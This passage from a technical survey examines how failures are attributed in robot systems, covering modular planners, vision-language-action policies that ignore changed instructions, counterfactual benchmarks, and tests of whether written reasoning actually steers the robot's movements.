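| Success | 19 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning failure | 17 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Navigation failure | 21 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
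| Manipulation failure | 43 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47, even though one of the aids was meant to prevent them. The arm did not necessarily get worse, because 12 of the 47 episodes had originally failed at planning or navigation, and the robot presumably got further in them before failing at manipulation. Empty or misaligned grasps fell from ten to three, and most of the remaining failures were wrong placements, dropped objects and collisions.

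Wang and colleagues caution against treating these results as a one-to-one causal breakdown. That seems right even though the aids clearly worked, since an aid can help even if the diagnosis behind it is partly wrong. Success rose from 18% to 49% on new scenes, and from five to 13 out of 20 trials on a real robot.

### When neither repair is enough

The six planning failures that became manipulation failures suggest a problem with any rule that assigns one cause to each episode. Suppose the task is to put bread in a basket, but the planner tells the VLA to put it in a bowl on the same counter. The VLA then releases the bread 10 cm short of the bowl.

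| Planner's instruction | Release | Where the bread lands | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bread in the bowl" | 10 cm short | On the counter near the bowl | Fails |
| Repaired: "Put the bread in the basket" | 10 cm short | On the counter near the basket | Fails |
| "Put the bread in the bowl" | Repaired | In the bowl | Fails |
| Repaired: "Put the bread in the basket" | Repaired | In the basket | Succeeds |

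Repairing either component alone would still leave the task failing, so a repair test that measures only task success would not identify either fault. Under the earliest-uncorrected-error rule, the episode is a planning failure because the wrong instruction came before the bad release. If an engineer fixed the planner, the same rule would make it a manipulation failure. Both labels describe a real fault, but a team that saw only the first would expect a better planner to make the task succeed.

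The repair made last gets the credit, because the task succeeds only once both the planner and the release are fixed. Averaging over both orders gives each repair half the credit. This is reasonable, but it requires results for every combination of repairs. Two components have four combinations and five have 32, and on a real robot each combination would need several trials.

In this example, checking the intermediate results takes less work. An observer can compare the planner's instruction with the user's request, then where the bread landed with the instruction. Both faults show up in a single run. REFLECT's method might find only one of them. Because the bread never reaches the bowl, the step fails its check, and the method queries GPT-4 about the execution.

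The mobile-manipulation results give only limited evidence of how often episodes need two repairs. Wang and colleagues removed each aid in turn from the finished system, which reduced the number of successes by 8, 6, 12 and 7. If every rescued episode had needed exactly one aid, these losses would add up to the total gain of 28. They add up to 33, as expected if some episodes needed two aids and were counted twice. On the new scenes, however, the losses add up to 32 and the gain was 31, so the effect may be small.

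### The first output that the next stage can't use

*NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns a failed action to the first stage whose output the next stage can't reliably use. The robot plans a step, such as stacking a block, by generating short videos of a human hand doing it. The system selects a plausible video, estimates the depth of the scene, tracks the block in 3D and converts its path into a movement for the arm. After a failure, the researchers inspect each stage's output. If a distorted depth estimate leads to an unusable path, they attribute the failure to depth estimation, even though tracking produced the path.

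The rule for mobile manipulation compares errors across an episode, whereas this one follows data through the stages of a single action, which makes sense when each stage depends directly on the one before. In 30 trials of three tasks, the failure rate was 20.0% for tracking, 12.9% for depth estimation, 6.7% for correcting the size and position of the tracked hand, 5.9% for grasping, and 1.2% each for selecting a video and checking the result.

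These rates are not comparable with the shares for mobile manipulation, because they include errors the robot recovered from, which Wang and colleagues' rule ignores. The NovaPlan robot failed seven of its 30 trials. Most trials had two or three planned actions, so a tracking failure rate of 20% implies more than seven failures from tracking alone, and the robot must have recovered from some of them.

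NovaPlan's rule can also miss an output that is wrong but usable. Suppose the user asks for the red block and the planner chooses the green one. The video shows a hand moving the green block, the depth estimate is accurate, and the tracker follows the block. Because every stage receives usable input, the rule assigns no failure, and the error goes unnoticed unless someone compares the plan with the request. This gap probably made no difference in these trials, because Fu and colleagues judged all of the NovaPlan planner's proposed actions correct.

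The researchers also replaced one module at a time with a simpler version, the reverse of a repair test. Normally the system selects a physically possible video 98.8% of the time, partly by using lines that trace the object's motion. Without those lines, the rate fell to 42.4%, so a component that causes almost no failures can still be essential.

Attribution also depends on what backup a system has. When tracking the object gives an unstable path, NovaPlan can follow the hand in the video instead. Without this option, it completed 46.7% of trials, down from 76.7%. An observer would presumably have attributed many of the additional failures to object tracking, although the tracker was the same.

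### Records of skills and records of motions

An observer can trace an error only if the robot's records contain evidence of it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested what those records should contain. A coding agent wrote programs for simulated robot arms, received a report on the runs and revised its code. The researchers varied only the report. The table gives success rates on new scenes, in percent.

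| Report covers | All five tasks | Hanging a wrench | Packing syringes | Meshing gears | Inserting a USB-C plug | Routing a cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The episode as a whole | 25 | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Each motion | 36 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Each skill | 52 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 |

In the wrench task, the robot has to hang a wrench on a hook by the ring at its end. The wrench missed the hook because of an earlier error in estimating the ring's position. When the agent received only a report on the whole episode, it repeatedly rewrote the final reach, where the miss occurred. The skill report included the values each step returned, so the agent could see the wrong estimate, and success rose to 90%.

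Motion reports covered shorter intervals but were less useful here because they left out locating the ring, which isn't a motion. The agent could discover the error only after it had caused a wrong movement.

This is stronger evidence than agreement among reviewers, because the agent acts on its diagnosis and the change is tested in new scenes. But the result also depends on how well the agent can write a fix, so an agent that doesn't improve may still have found the right cause. In another part of the study, after two rounds of the same kind of feedback, Claude Opus 5 (at its highest reasoning setting) rose from 45% to 74%, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 43% to 48%.

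More detailed reports didn't always help. For the syringes, a report on the whole episode led to 90% success and a skill report to 50%. Chen and colleagues explain that a syringe lying across the container's opening already makes the problem clear. For the gears, motion reports did slightly better than skill reports, but a program for that task usually solved all ten test scenes or none, so one or two programs may account for the difference.

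The form of the record also affected average success, which was 30% when the report gave object positions in the coordinates of the whole scene and 40% when it gave the same information relative to the objects, such as the gripper's distance from the wrench. Labels for important parts, such as the ring and the hook, raised average success to 52%. A log can therefore contain the evidence for a correct attribution but present it in a form that the reader fails to use.

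### A skill with no readable steps

In the mobile-manipulation system, the readable record includes the planner's instruction to the VLA, such as "put the bread in the basket", but not the reasons for what the VLA does next. If the bread ends up somewhere else in the kitchen, the record doesn't explain why.

If the instruction was correct but the bread is in the bowl, the VLA may have ignored the word "basket" (a goal error), mistaken the bowl for the basket (a knowledge error) or aimed for the basket and missed (a capability error). Under Wang and colleagues' categories, all three would presumably count as incorrect placements, and so as manipulation failures.

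This affects most of the failures in the study. The VLA both drove the robot and manipulated objects, so 64 of the 81 original failures (79%) had labels for actions it carried out. The planner is partly responsible for some of them, since it could have detected that the robot was too far from the counter and told it to move.

As the aids removed other failures, manipulation's share of the failures rose from 53% to 89%. A more reliable planner makes the robot more useful, but it also concentrates the remaining failures in the part that observers understand least. The problem is greater for an end-to-end policy such as Xiaomi Robotics 1, which has no subtask instructions for a reviewer to check. It completed 44% of the same 100 episodes, almost as many as the finished modular system.

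The gripper adjustment could provide some evidence about the VLA because it estimates the target's position itself. If an engineer logged that estimate before each call, a reviewer could compare it with the arm's path. If the gripper stops 2 cm from the basket's estimated position, it probably made a movement error. If it goes straight to a bowl 30 cm away, the VLA probably had the wrong target, although the log wouldn't show whether it had ignored the word "basket" or confused the two containers. To find out whether the word affects the movement at all, a tester would have to change the instruction and keep the scene the same.

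## End-to-end policies given a changed instruction

When a user asks a VLA for the lemonade and the arm moves towards the cola, there is no text between the instruction and the movement for an observer to read. The observer can still change the instruction or the scene and see whether the movement changes. Several research groups did this in 2026 and found that VLAs often skilfully carry out the task they were trained to do in a scene, even when the instruction asks for a different one. The tests provide stronger evidence for this behaviour than for its cause.

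### From images and words to a movement

At each step *t*, a VLA computes an action from the current observation and the instruction. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) writes this as aₜ = π(oₜ, l). The observation o changes as the robot moves, while the instruction l stays the same throughout the task.

The network divides the camera images into patches and the sentence into short pieces of text, then turns each patch or piece into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens enter a vision-language model already trained on many images and texts. In each layer, attention lets a token take in a weighted mixture of the others. After several layers, the token for a patch of the counter may also carry information about the word "lemonade".

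An action component then turns the tokens into movement. In the policy GR00T N1.7, the vision-language model passes this component one vector per token (*Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, 2026). This component usually outputs a chunk of several successive movements. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 so that it predicted ten movements, carried out the first five and then observed the scene again.

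π0.5 produces each chunk by flow matching. It starts with random numbers in place of movements and adjusts them in small steps:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ × v

A is the chunk, τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk), and δ is the step size. The network predicts the adjustment v from the current chunk, the images and the instruction. The starting noise does not depend on the instruction, so the instruction can influence the arm only through v. If v is the same for "the cola, please" and "the lemonade, please", the arm makes the same movement.

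A SayCan log contains a score and a success estimate for every option, and a Code as Policies program stores the name of its target. A VLA need not contain any of these. It may have internal equivalents, but its training only requires the movements to match the demonstrations. An engineer can measure how much the instruction changes the movement by computing v with and without it, but the difference has no label such as "lemonade".

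### Success without an instruction

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a VLA trained with instructions to the same model trained on images alone. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, the version with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of trials and the image-only version in 44.6%. At 50 trials per task, some of that gap could be chance.

The second version, which had never received any instructions, could succeed because the scenes usually made the task obvious. If a can was next to an open drawer, for example, the task was to put the can in the drawer and close it. A high success rate on such tasks therefore does not show that a robot followed its instruction, since a robot with no instruction does almost as well.

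The same comparison on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, shows when language becomes necessary. Lian and colleagues again trained one version without instructions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (*When Vision Overrides Language*, 2026) took three policies trained with instructions and removed the instruction only at test time. The table gives success rates in percent, first with the instruction and then without it.

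| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' VLA, trained without instructions | 97.8 / 90.2 | 98.8 / 99.6 | 92.0 / 86.0 | 97.4 / 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed at test | 97.6 / 83.2 | 98.4 / 98.2 | 94.5 / 85.0 | 97.9 / 10.0 |
| π0, instruction removed at test | 96.8 / 28.0 | 98.8 / 26.8 | 85.2 / 15.6 | 95.8 / 3.4 |
| π0.5, instruction removed at test | 98.8 / 68.2 | 98.2 / 56.6 | 92.4 / 71.6 | 98.0 / 10.2 |

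In the first three suites, each scene has one task. In Goal, ten tasks share the same scene, so a robot that picked one at random and carried it out perfectly would succeed about 10% of the time. Three of the four policies succeed at very close to that rate.

Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

I(l; a | v) ≤ H(l | v)

The image is v. H(l | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the image, and I(l; a | v) is the information the instruction and the action share beyond what the image provides. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, H(l | v) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With one task per scene, H(l | v) is zero, and the policy can learn to match the demonstrations from the image without using the instruction.

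Lian and colleagues conclude that standard VLAs trained on such data in effect ignore language. Their pilot doesn't quite show this. The policy they trained without instructions shows that the benchmark doesn't require them, but a policy trained with instructions may still use them. In their tests on another benchmark, SimplerEnv, the version trained on images alone almost never succeeded, while the ordinary version succeeded in 55.2% of trials, so the instructions evidently helped there.

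Removing the instruction at test time lowered π0's average from 94.2% to 18.5%, but this result is ambiguous in a different way. The drop may mean that π0 relies heavily on what the instruction says, or it may reflect that an empty instruction was unfamiliar, because π0 had always received a sentence in training.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, separated the two possibilities by corrupting the instruction instead of deleting it. On LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 completed the original task in 98.2% of trials with the correct instruction, in 96.6% when random nouns replaced the object names, and in 64.9% when an unrelated sentence replaced the whole instruction. So π0.5 did better when the sentence resembled a robot instruction, but which object it named hardly mattered. On the Goal suite, the corresponding rates were 98.0%, 81.5% and 11.7%. There π0.5 needed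 the instruction to choose a task, although words such as "open" or "on" may often have been enough.

### Asking for another task in a familiar scene

A changed instruction is a more informative test than a missing one, because it gives the robot something else to do. Fang, Feng and colleagues built such a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, by writing new instructions that the robot could carry out in LIBERO's existing scenes. It has four suites. The 15 tasks in CF-Spatial ask for objects that were previously only in the background, and the ten in CF-Object ask for a different object from the trained one. CF-Long has ten multi-step tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that were not in the LIBERO training data. Each policy had 50 trials per task.

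The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the requested task. They recorded the same for the task the policy had learned in that scene. The table gives averages over the four suites, in percent.

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the trained task's object | Completed the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
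| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

When given an instruction for a different task, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the trained task in more than three-quarters of trials. π0.5 completed the trained task more than four times as often as the requested one. An ordinary success rate would count completing the trained task as a failure, the same as dropping something or not moving.

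Fang, Feng and colleagues attribute the failures to vision shortcuts, learned tendencies to choose the action from the scene and ignore the instruction. To test this, they removed the trained task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the instructions. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and completed tasks from 20.0% to 40.0%. The robots could therefore carry out many of the requested movements, so a capability error can't explain those failures. Some of the increase in contact may be due to chance, since an arm is more likely to touch the right object by accident in a less crowded scene.

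The same researchers also trained π0.5 on a real arm, with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two others. They recorded which object the arm went for, so wrong choices can be distinguished from missed grasps. In a scene with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, the task with 20 demonstrations was to pick up the Coke. When asked for the Sprite or the Fanta, the arm went for the wrong can in one of 20 trials. It went for the correct can in the other 19, picking it up in 12 and missing the grasp in seven.

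With three identical cups, the pattern reversed. The policy had been trained to pick up the middle cup. When asked for the left cup, the arm reached for the middle one in eight of ten trials, and when asked for the right cup, it did so in seven. It picked up the middle cup all 15 times. A weak grasp or confusion between two kinds of object can't explain these errors, but the policy may not have learned what "left" refers to.

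In a third scene, π0.5 had been trained to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the policy often added the banana too, the opposite of SayCan's early stop. SayCan's log would contain a score for "done" after the apple, but an observer of π0.5 sees only that the arm kept moving.

### Amplifying the effect of the words

Fang, Feng and colleagues' proposed correction, Counterfactual Action Guidance, computes each chunk of movement with the instruction and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

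a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

If ω is 1, the robot moves as usual. The researchers used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT. Suppose π0.5 would move the gripper 4 cm left, towards the cola, with no instruction, and 3 cm left when told "bring me the lemonade". With ω = 1.5, the gripper moves 4 + 1.5 × (3 − 4) = 2.5 cm, still towards the cola. The direction would reverse only if ω were above 4, and the researchers found that very large values make the movements less accurate.

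They computed a_without in two ways, either by running the same policy with an empty instruction or by using a second policy trained on images alone.

| π0.5 on LIBERO-CF | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Correction, empty instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Correction, second policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

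The correction helps, but it stops policies from completing the trained task much more often than it gets them to complete the requested one. With the second policy, completion of the trained task fell by 24.7 percentage points, while completion of the requested task rose by only 8.5. The difference was larger for OpenVLA-OFT, where completion of the trained task fell from 78.6% to 41.0% and completion of the requested task rose from 0.4% to 2.1%.

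On the real arm, the correction raised contact with the correct object by an average of 9.4 percentage points and task success by 17.2. In the three-cup scene, however, the arm still went for the correct cup in only three of ten "left" trials and four of ten "right" trials.

Zhang and colleagues independently tested the version of the correction with an empty instruction and got mixed results. On three of the LIBERO-CF suites, it raised the share of trials in which π0.5 first closed its gripper on the requested object from 17.7% to 24.7%. On the original LIBERO tasks, however, success fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. When the researchers moved the requested object and kept the instruction the same, the correction made no improvement on average, and it made the results worse for one object. π0.5 reached a relocated can of alphabet soup in 21 of 50 trials without the correction, but in only 5 with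 it. The gripper mostly closed on the butter instead, which now stood in the soup's usual place. Making the word "soup" more influential seems to have strengthened the policy's tendency to reach for that place.

### Intention scores and nearly empty tables

*From Intention to Execution*, a 2025 suite by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, scores intention, grasping and completion separately. The fine-tuned π0 usually came close to the right object but finished the task much less often. This looks like the reverse of the LIBERO-CF results, where the policies usually chose the wrong object and handled it well.

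The scenes probably account for much of the difference. In the tasks that the suite extends, the scenes contain only the object to move and the place to put it, so an arm that has learned to pick up whatever is movable will come close to the correct object without using the instruction. π0's intention score on those tasks was 99.0%. When the researchers added distracting objects and described the target indirectly, as in "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for a carrot, the score fell to 38.9%. A high intention score is therefore evidence of instruction following only if the scene contains another plausible target.

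The scores are more useful for comparing instructions within the suite. When the instruction described an object by its appearance, as in "a purple object" for an eggplant, π0's intention score fell from 99.0% to 95.5% and its completion score fell from 59.8% to 43.1%. When the instruction also told the robot what not to pick up, the intention score fell from 95.9% to 71.9%. Describing the object seems mainly to have disrupted how the robot handled it, while negation also affected which object it chose.

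The grasping score also reflects more than grasping skill. In some cases, changing only where the robot had to put an object changed the success rate for grasping that object by up to 40 percentage points. A modular stack would normally run `pick_up("carrot")` the same way whether the carrot was going on a plate or a keyboard. In a VLA, the destination can affect the grasp through either the instruction or the image, so a missed grasp may not be a fault in grasping alone.

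### One instruction for a whole trajectory

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (*APT*, 2026) attribute the weak influence of language to the form of the training data. A demonstration with 200 camera frames gives the policy 200 different pairs of images and movements, all with the same instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues add that an instruction usually has only dozens of tokens, while the images have hundreds or thousands.

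According to Xu and colleagues, the problem is worst when the action component starts from random values. It quickly learns to predict movements from images, and the corrections it sends back during training damage the vision-language model's language abilities. They therefore train the action component on images and movements first and add the instructions afterwards. In one simulated pick-and-place test, this raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%.

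The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because LIBERO's Goal demonstrations also have one instruction each, and policies trained on them depend heavily on the instruction. Goal differs in that the scene doesn't determine the task. A long trajectory may make language slower to learn, but pairing each scene with one task makes language unnecessary.

The real-arm experiments support this account. Fang, Feng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four of the alternative tasks and kept 20 for each trained task. With no demonstrations of the alternatives, π0.5 completed them in 3 of 40 trials. With one demonstration of each, it completed them in 8 trials, and with two, in 22. Each new demonstration still had one instruction for the whole trajectory, but the scene now had more than one possible task. The extra demonstrations also taught the arm the movements themselves, so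 the results don't isolate the effect of language.

The evidence for Xu and colleagues' remedy is less consistent across laboratories. They report that π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of trials on the changed-instruction tests of LIBERO-PRO. On three of the same suites, Zhang and colleagues measured average success rates of 29.6% for π0.5 and only 30.9% for Xu and colleagues' policy. The two groups may have tested different versions of the policies, but the large gap between their results for π0.5 makes it hard to say how much the remedy contributes.

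### Three explanations for a skilful wrong action

A robot that neatly picks up the middle cup when asked for the left one resembles the CoinRun agent, which ran skilfully to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Its behavior also fits Shah and colleagues' broad definition of goal misgeneralization. But the resemblance doesn't show that the policy has a goal that would guide it in a new situation. The scene or the instruction may have triggered a memorized movement.

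Suppose a robot was trained on demonstrations from three kitchens. In the first, it always took the cola from the left of the counter. In the second, it always took the lemonade, also from the left, and in the third, the juice from the middle. The robot is then returned to the first kitchen, with the cola on the left, the lemonade on the right and the juice at the back. A user asks for the lemonade, and the robot picks up the cola. Two changes would help to separate the possible explanations for this error.

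| Change | The policy pursues the cola | The scene triggers a movement | The word triggers a movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the cola and the juice, and ask for the lemonade again | Arm goes to the back | Arm goes left | Arm goes left |
| Leave everything in place and ask for the juice | Arm goes left | Arm goes left | Arm goes to the middle |

Zhang and colleagues ran similar experiments with six VLAs. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the usual target location for the scene regardless of the instruction. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 used the instruction but took the wrong object, because they went to where the requested object had stood in training and a different object was there now.

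Jiang and colleagues describe π0.5 differently. When they asked for another visible object in LIBERO's Object scenes, π0.5 went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials and for the requested object in 13.0%. GR00T N1.7 went for the original target in 96.5%. Jiang and colleagues attribute these results to habits tied to the scene. The two accounts of π0.5 may partly describe the same movements. If the soup now stands where the butter stood in training, an arm that reaches for the butter's usual place will pick up the soup, and an observer who records only the object will conclude that the robot is repeating the soup task. Recording the place as well, in scenes where the two explanations predict different places, would show which explanation fits.

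How far an object moves also matters. According to *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a VLA that had chosen the wrong target still tracked that object when it was moved. Such tracking does not show that the robot is pursuing a goal, because a memorized movement can include small visual corrections. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 reached every requested object less than 20 cm from its training position, 55% of those at 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those further away. π0 reached 42.5% of the nearest objects and none of the others. Moving the cola by 10 cm would therefore be a poor test of whether the robot pursues it.

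### Whether the words reached the action component

The instruction may also have had no effect on the movement. A tester can check this by trying many different requests in the same scene. If the arm moves the same way for all of them, the words make no practical difference there. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a policy that kept reaching for the original fruit in all ten trials after the instruction named another one. The paper locates the fault in the action component. The behaviour alone doesn't support this, because the same result would occur if the vision-language model had lost the new fruit's name before the action component could use it.

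A changed instruction can also change the movement without the policy using the meaning of the words, since the policy may have learned only that one string of letters goes with one trajectory. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* sets a stricter test for two tasks that differ only in the landmark identifying which of two bowls to pick up. To pass, the arm must go to the correct bowl when the instruction uses a synonym absent from training, rarely do so when a made-up word takes the same position, and go to the other bowl when the instruction uses a synonym for the other landmark. In the kitchen, a tester could similarly ask for "the lemon drink", then "the blicket", then "the Coke".

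A similar test can reveal a knowledge error. If the robot takes the cola because it can't tell the drinks apart, it should choose inconsistently when the cola is removed and it is asked for the lemonade and the juice in turn. If it picks the right drink each time, it can connect those names with the right objects, and the presence of the cola interfered.

Changing the request or the scene cannot show whether an instruction was lost or outweighed, because in both cases the arm goes to the cola for every request. Jiang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover the requested object from the policies' internal activations with high accuracy, even though the arm rarely went to that object. But the object's name is part of the input, so some trace of it is likely to survive, and the classifier's success doesn't show that the action component uses it. Zhang and colleagues found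 internal differences between π0 and π0.5, although both mostly returned to the training place, and they had to block connections inside the networks to learn what the differences meant.

Counterfactual Action Guidance partly avoids this problem because it needs only the policy's outputs. It can only amplify a difference that the instruction has already made to the movement. If the amplified movement takes the arm to the lemonade when the user asks for lemonade, and to the juice when the user asks for juice, then the instruction must have reached the action component but affected the original movement too weakly. On CF-Object, the correction with a second policy raised π0.5's contact with the requested object from 11.4% to 34.0%, so the instruction probably had this weak effect in a fair number of trials. However, part of the amplified difference may come from the second policy's separate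 training and not from the instruction. A failed correction is much less informative, because the instruction may have had no influence or may have pushed the arm towards the lemonade's old place on the left.

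## End-to-end policies with a readable subtask or goal signal

Behaviour alone can't show whether a VLA lost an instruction or kept it but gave other inputs more weight, so researchers have looked for more readable signals. They have had the network write its next step in words, trained separate vision and language factors, and changed the internal signals of an already trained network.

### A subtask written before the movement

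π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, can write a short subtask before it moves. If someone asks it to put away the dishes, it might write "pick up the plate". *π0.5* (2025) expresses this as a product:

π(a, s | o, l) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, l)

Here l is the request, s is the written subtask, a is the chunk of movements, and o is the camera images together with the robot's joint positions. The same network computes both factors, and it updates the subtask less often than the movements.

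Once the robot has written a subtask, its movement depends on that subtask and the images, and no longer on the original request. The subtask therefore has the same role as a planner's output in a modular stack, and a person can replace it to run a repair test. If the robot writes "pick up the cola" after a request for lemonade, the error occurred by the time it wrote the subtask, whereas if it writes "pick up the lemonade" and takes the cola, the error occurred later.

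A model can generate a wrong subtask for the same reasons a planner can generate a wrong plan, such as misreading the request or overlooking a can. Even when the subtask is correct, the robot's movement may not follow it, because the movement also depends on the images and the equation doesn't require the network to use the subtask's words.

The failures of π0.5 on LIBERO probably show this weakness. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the input of the version it tested as the images, the instruction and two marker tokens, with no written subtask. If the other LIBERO tests used the same setup, they measured how well the movement follows a short command. A home robot that writes the subtask "pick up the soup" could then reach for where the soup used to be, as the simulated one did, although its more varied training may make this less likely.

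### Agreement between text and movement

Other VLAs write longer passages of reasoning. According to *Do What You Say* (2025), their training minimises a weighted sum of the errors in the text and the movement. Each term rewards one output for matching its recorded example, and neither requires the movement to depend on the text. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that supervised training alone therefore can't guarantee that the text influences the movement, and adds reinforcement learning to strengthen the link.

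*Do What You Say* calls the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome a faithfulness gap. That definition also covers execution errors, even when the plan correctly describes the robot's target. For example, a robot might write "pick up the lemonade", reach for it and drop it.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses "faithfulness" more narrowly, for text that reflects the process behind the action, and separates this from whether the text improves performance. Agreement between text and movement doesn't establish faithfulness. A robot that always reaches for the same spot can write "pick up the lemonade" and then do so because the lemonade happens to be there, even if the text has no effect on the movement. To check for faithfulness, a tester has to change the text and see whether the arm's movement changes.

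### Swapped names in the reasoning text

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on the policy DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new passage before each chunk of ten movements. For a task with a stove, the passage gives the knob's location and ends with "Turn the knob on the stove." The researchers replaced object names with those of other objects, so "stove" might become "cream cheese box". They used LIBERO's Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene, and ran 600 episodes in each condition.

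| Instruction | Reasoning text | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows amount to a repair test on the reasoning text. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, and correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 percentage points lost to that instruction. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points, so the text clearly influences the robot's movement.

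Before the test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that inserting correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but a gap of 38.0 points remained. The wrong instruction probably still affected the movement directly. Some of the gap could also come from the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning, or from the insertion method, which gave the reasoning duplicate opening and closing markers.

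The second row is more worrying for someone monitoring the robot. The reasoning named the wrong objects throughout, yet the robot did what the instruction asked in about three-quarters of the episodes. An observer who read "cream cheese box" and stopped the robot would usually have interrupted a correct movement. Trinh and colleagues watched five of these episodes, all from one task. In the two that failed, the robot acted on the object named in the altered text. Swapping names lowered success by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three LIBERO suites, presumably because the robot's actions there depend less on the words.

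Other policies may give the text more weight. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment that paired GraspVLA's reasoning with mismatched instructions. The policy completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none. Its reasoning would be a good guide to its target, at least under those conditions, but an engineer has to check this separately for each policy.

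A successful repair does not reveal which kind of error caused the failure, because correct reasoning supplies more than a goal. In the stove test, the network generated the replacement passages from the current image, and they included the object's location and the next movement. The repair could therefore have corrected a wrong goal, a mistake about the knob's position or a bad choice of next step.

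Changing one phrase at a time would separate these, but only for phrases that affect the arm. According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), Trinh and colleagues also found that DeepThinkVLA's movements respond to object names in the text but not to spatial terms or the order of steps. If the text says "the left cup" and the arm goes to the middle one, correcting or rewording "left" would probably not change the movement. *When Reasoning Helps Action* itself presents a monitor that predicts, before the robot moves, whether the reasoning will turn out to be correct. The monitor could catch a wrong object name, but not a case where the text is correct and the arm doesn't follow it.

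Human corrections have also helped when the instruction was already correct. Trinh and colleagues report that Embodied Chain-of-Thought, an earlier policy, went from 32% to 80% success on its hardest tasks when its developers used a person's feedback to rewrite its reasoning. Changing the text could fix many of those failures, whatever had caused them.

### A vision-only factor and a language factor

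Lian and colleagues, whose pilot showed how much a VLA can do from images alone, tried to give language a separate role during training. Their method, LangForce, starts from Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, l) = p(a | v) × p(l | a, v) / p(l | v)

The factor p(a | v) is the vision-only prior, the probability of a movement given just the image. The rest of the formula measures how much better the movement explains the instruction than the image alone does. LangForce aims to increase the logarithm of π(a | v, l) / p(a | v). Suppose a reach for the lemonade has a probability of 0.2 given the image alone. If the instruction "bring me the lemonade" raises this to 0.9, the ratio is 4.5. If the policy ignores the instruction, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

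The action component receives information from the vision-language model only through 64 learned tokens. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In one training branch, the 64 tokens come before the instruction and can use only the image. In the other, they come after the instruction and can use both the image and the instruction. At test time, the robot runs only the second branch.

On SimplerEnv, LangForce averaged 66.5% success, compared with 55.2% for the same architecture trained normally. Success rose by 15.0 percentage points on putting an eggplant in a basket and by 13.6 on putting a carrot on a plate. Success rates don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right object and how much from handling it better.

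There is also some doubt about why the method works. The training loss, as printed, rewards the network for predicting the words of the instruction with the help of the 64 tokens from the image-only branch, and doesn't compute the ratio above. Those tokens contain only information from the image, so they can't show whether a movement depends on the instruction. Training on both branches may still help, but the Bayes' rule explanation only loosely fits this loss.

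To help trace a failure, an engineer could run the image-only branch, which never receives the instruction, as a comparison. If both branches send the arm to the cola after a request for lemonade, the instruction probably made little difference. If only the branch with the instruction does so, the instruction affected the movement in the wrong way. However, that branch produces the whole movement, so its failures include missed grasps as well as misread instructions. An engineer also can't replace one factor in LangForce to test whether that fixes the failure, because the robot never multiplies two separate outputs.

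An earlier design comes closer to separate parts. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, factor the policy as

π(a | v, l) ∝ p(a | v) × L(l | v, a)

and train the two factors one after the other. Their system, BayesVLA, first learns which movements are possible in a scene, without any instructions. It then learns a likelihood L, which says how well each movement fits the instruction. Before the robot touches anything, an existing grasp model proposes several ways of gripping the visible objects. The language component gives each proposal a probability, and a motion planner takes the arm to the chosen one.

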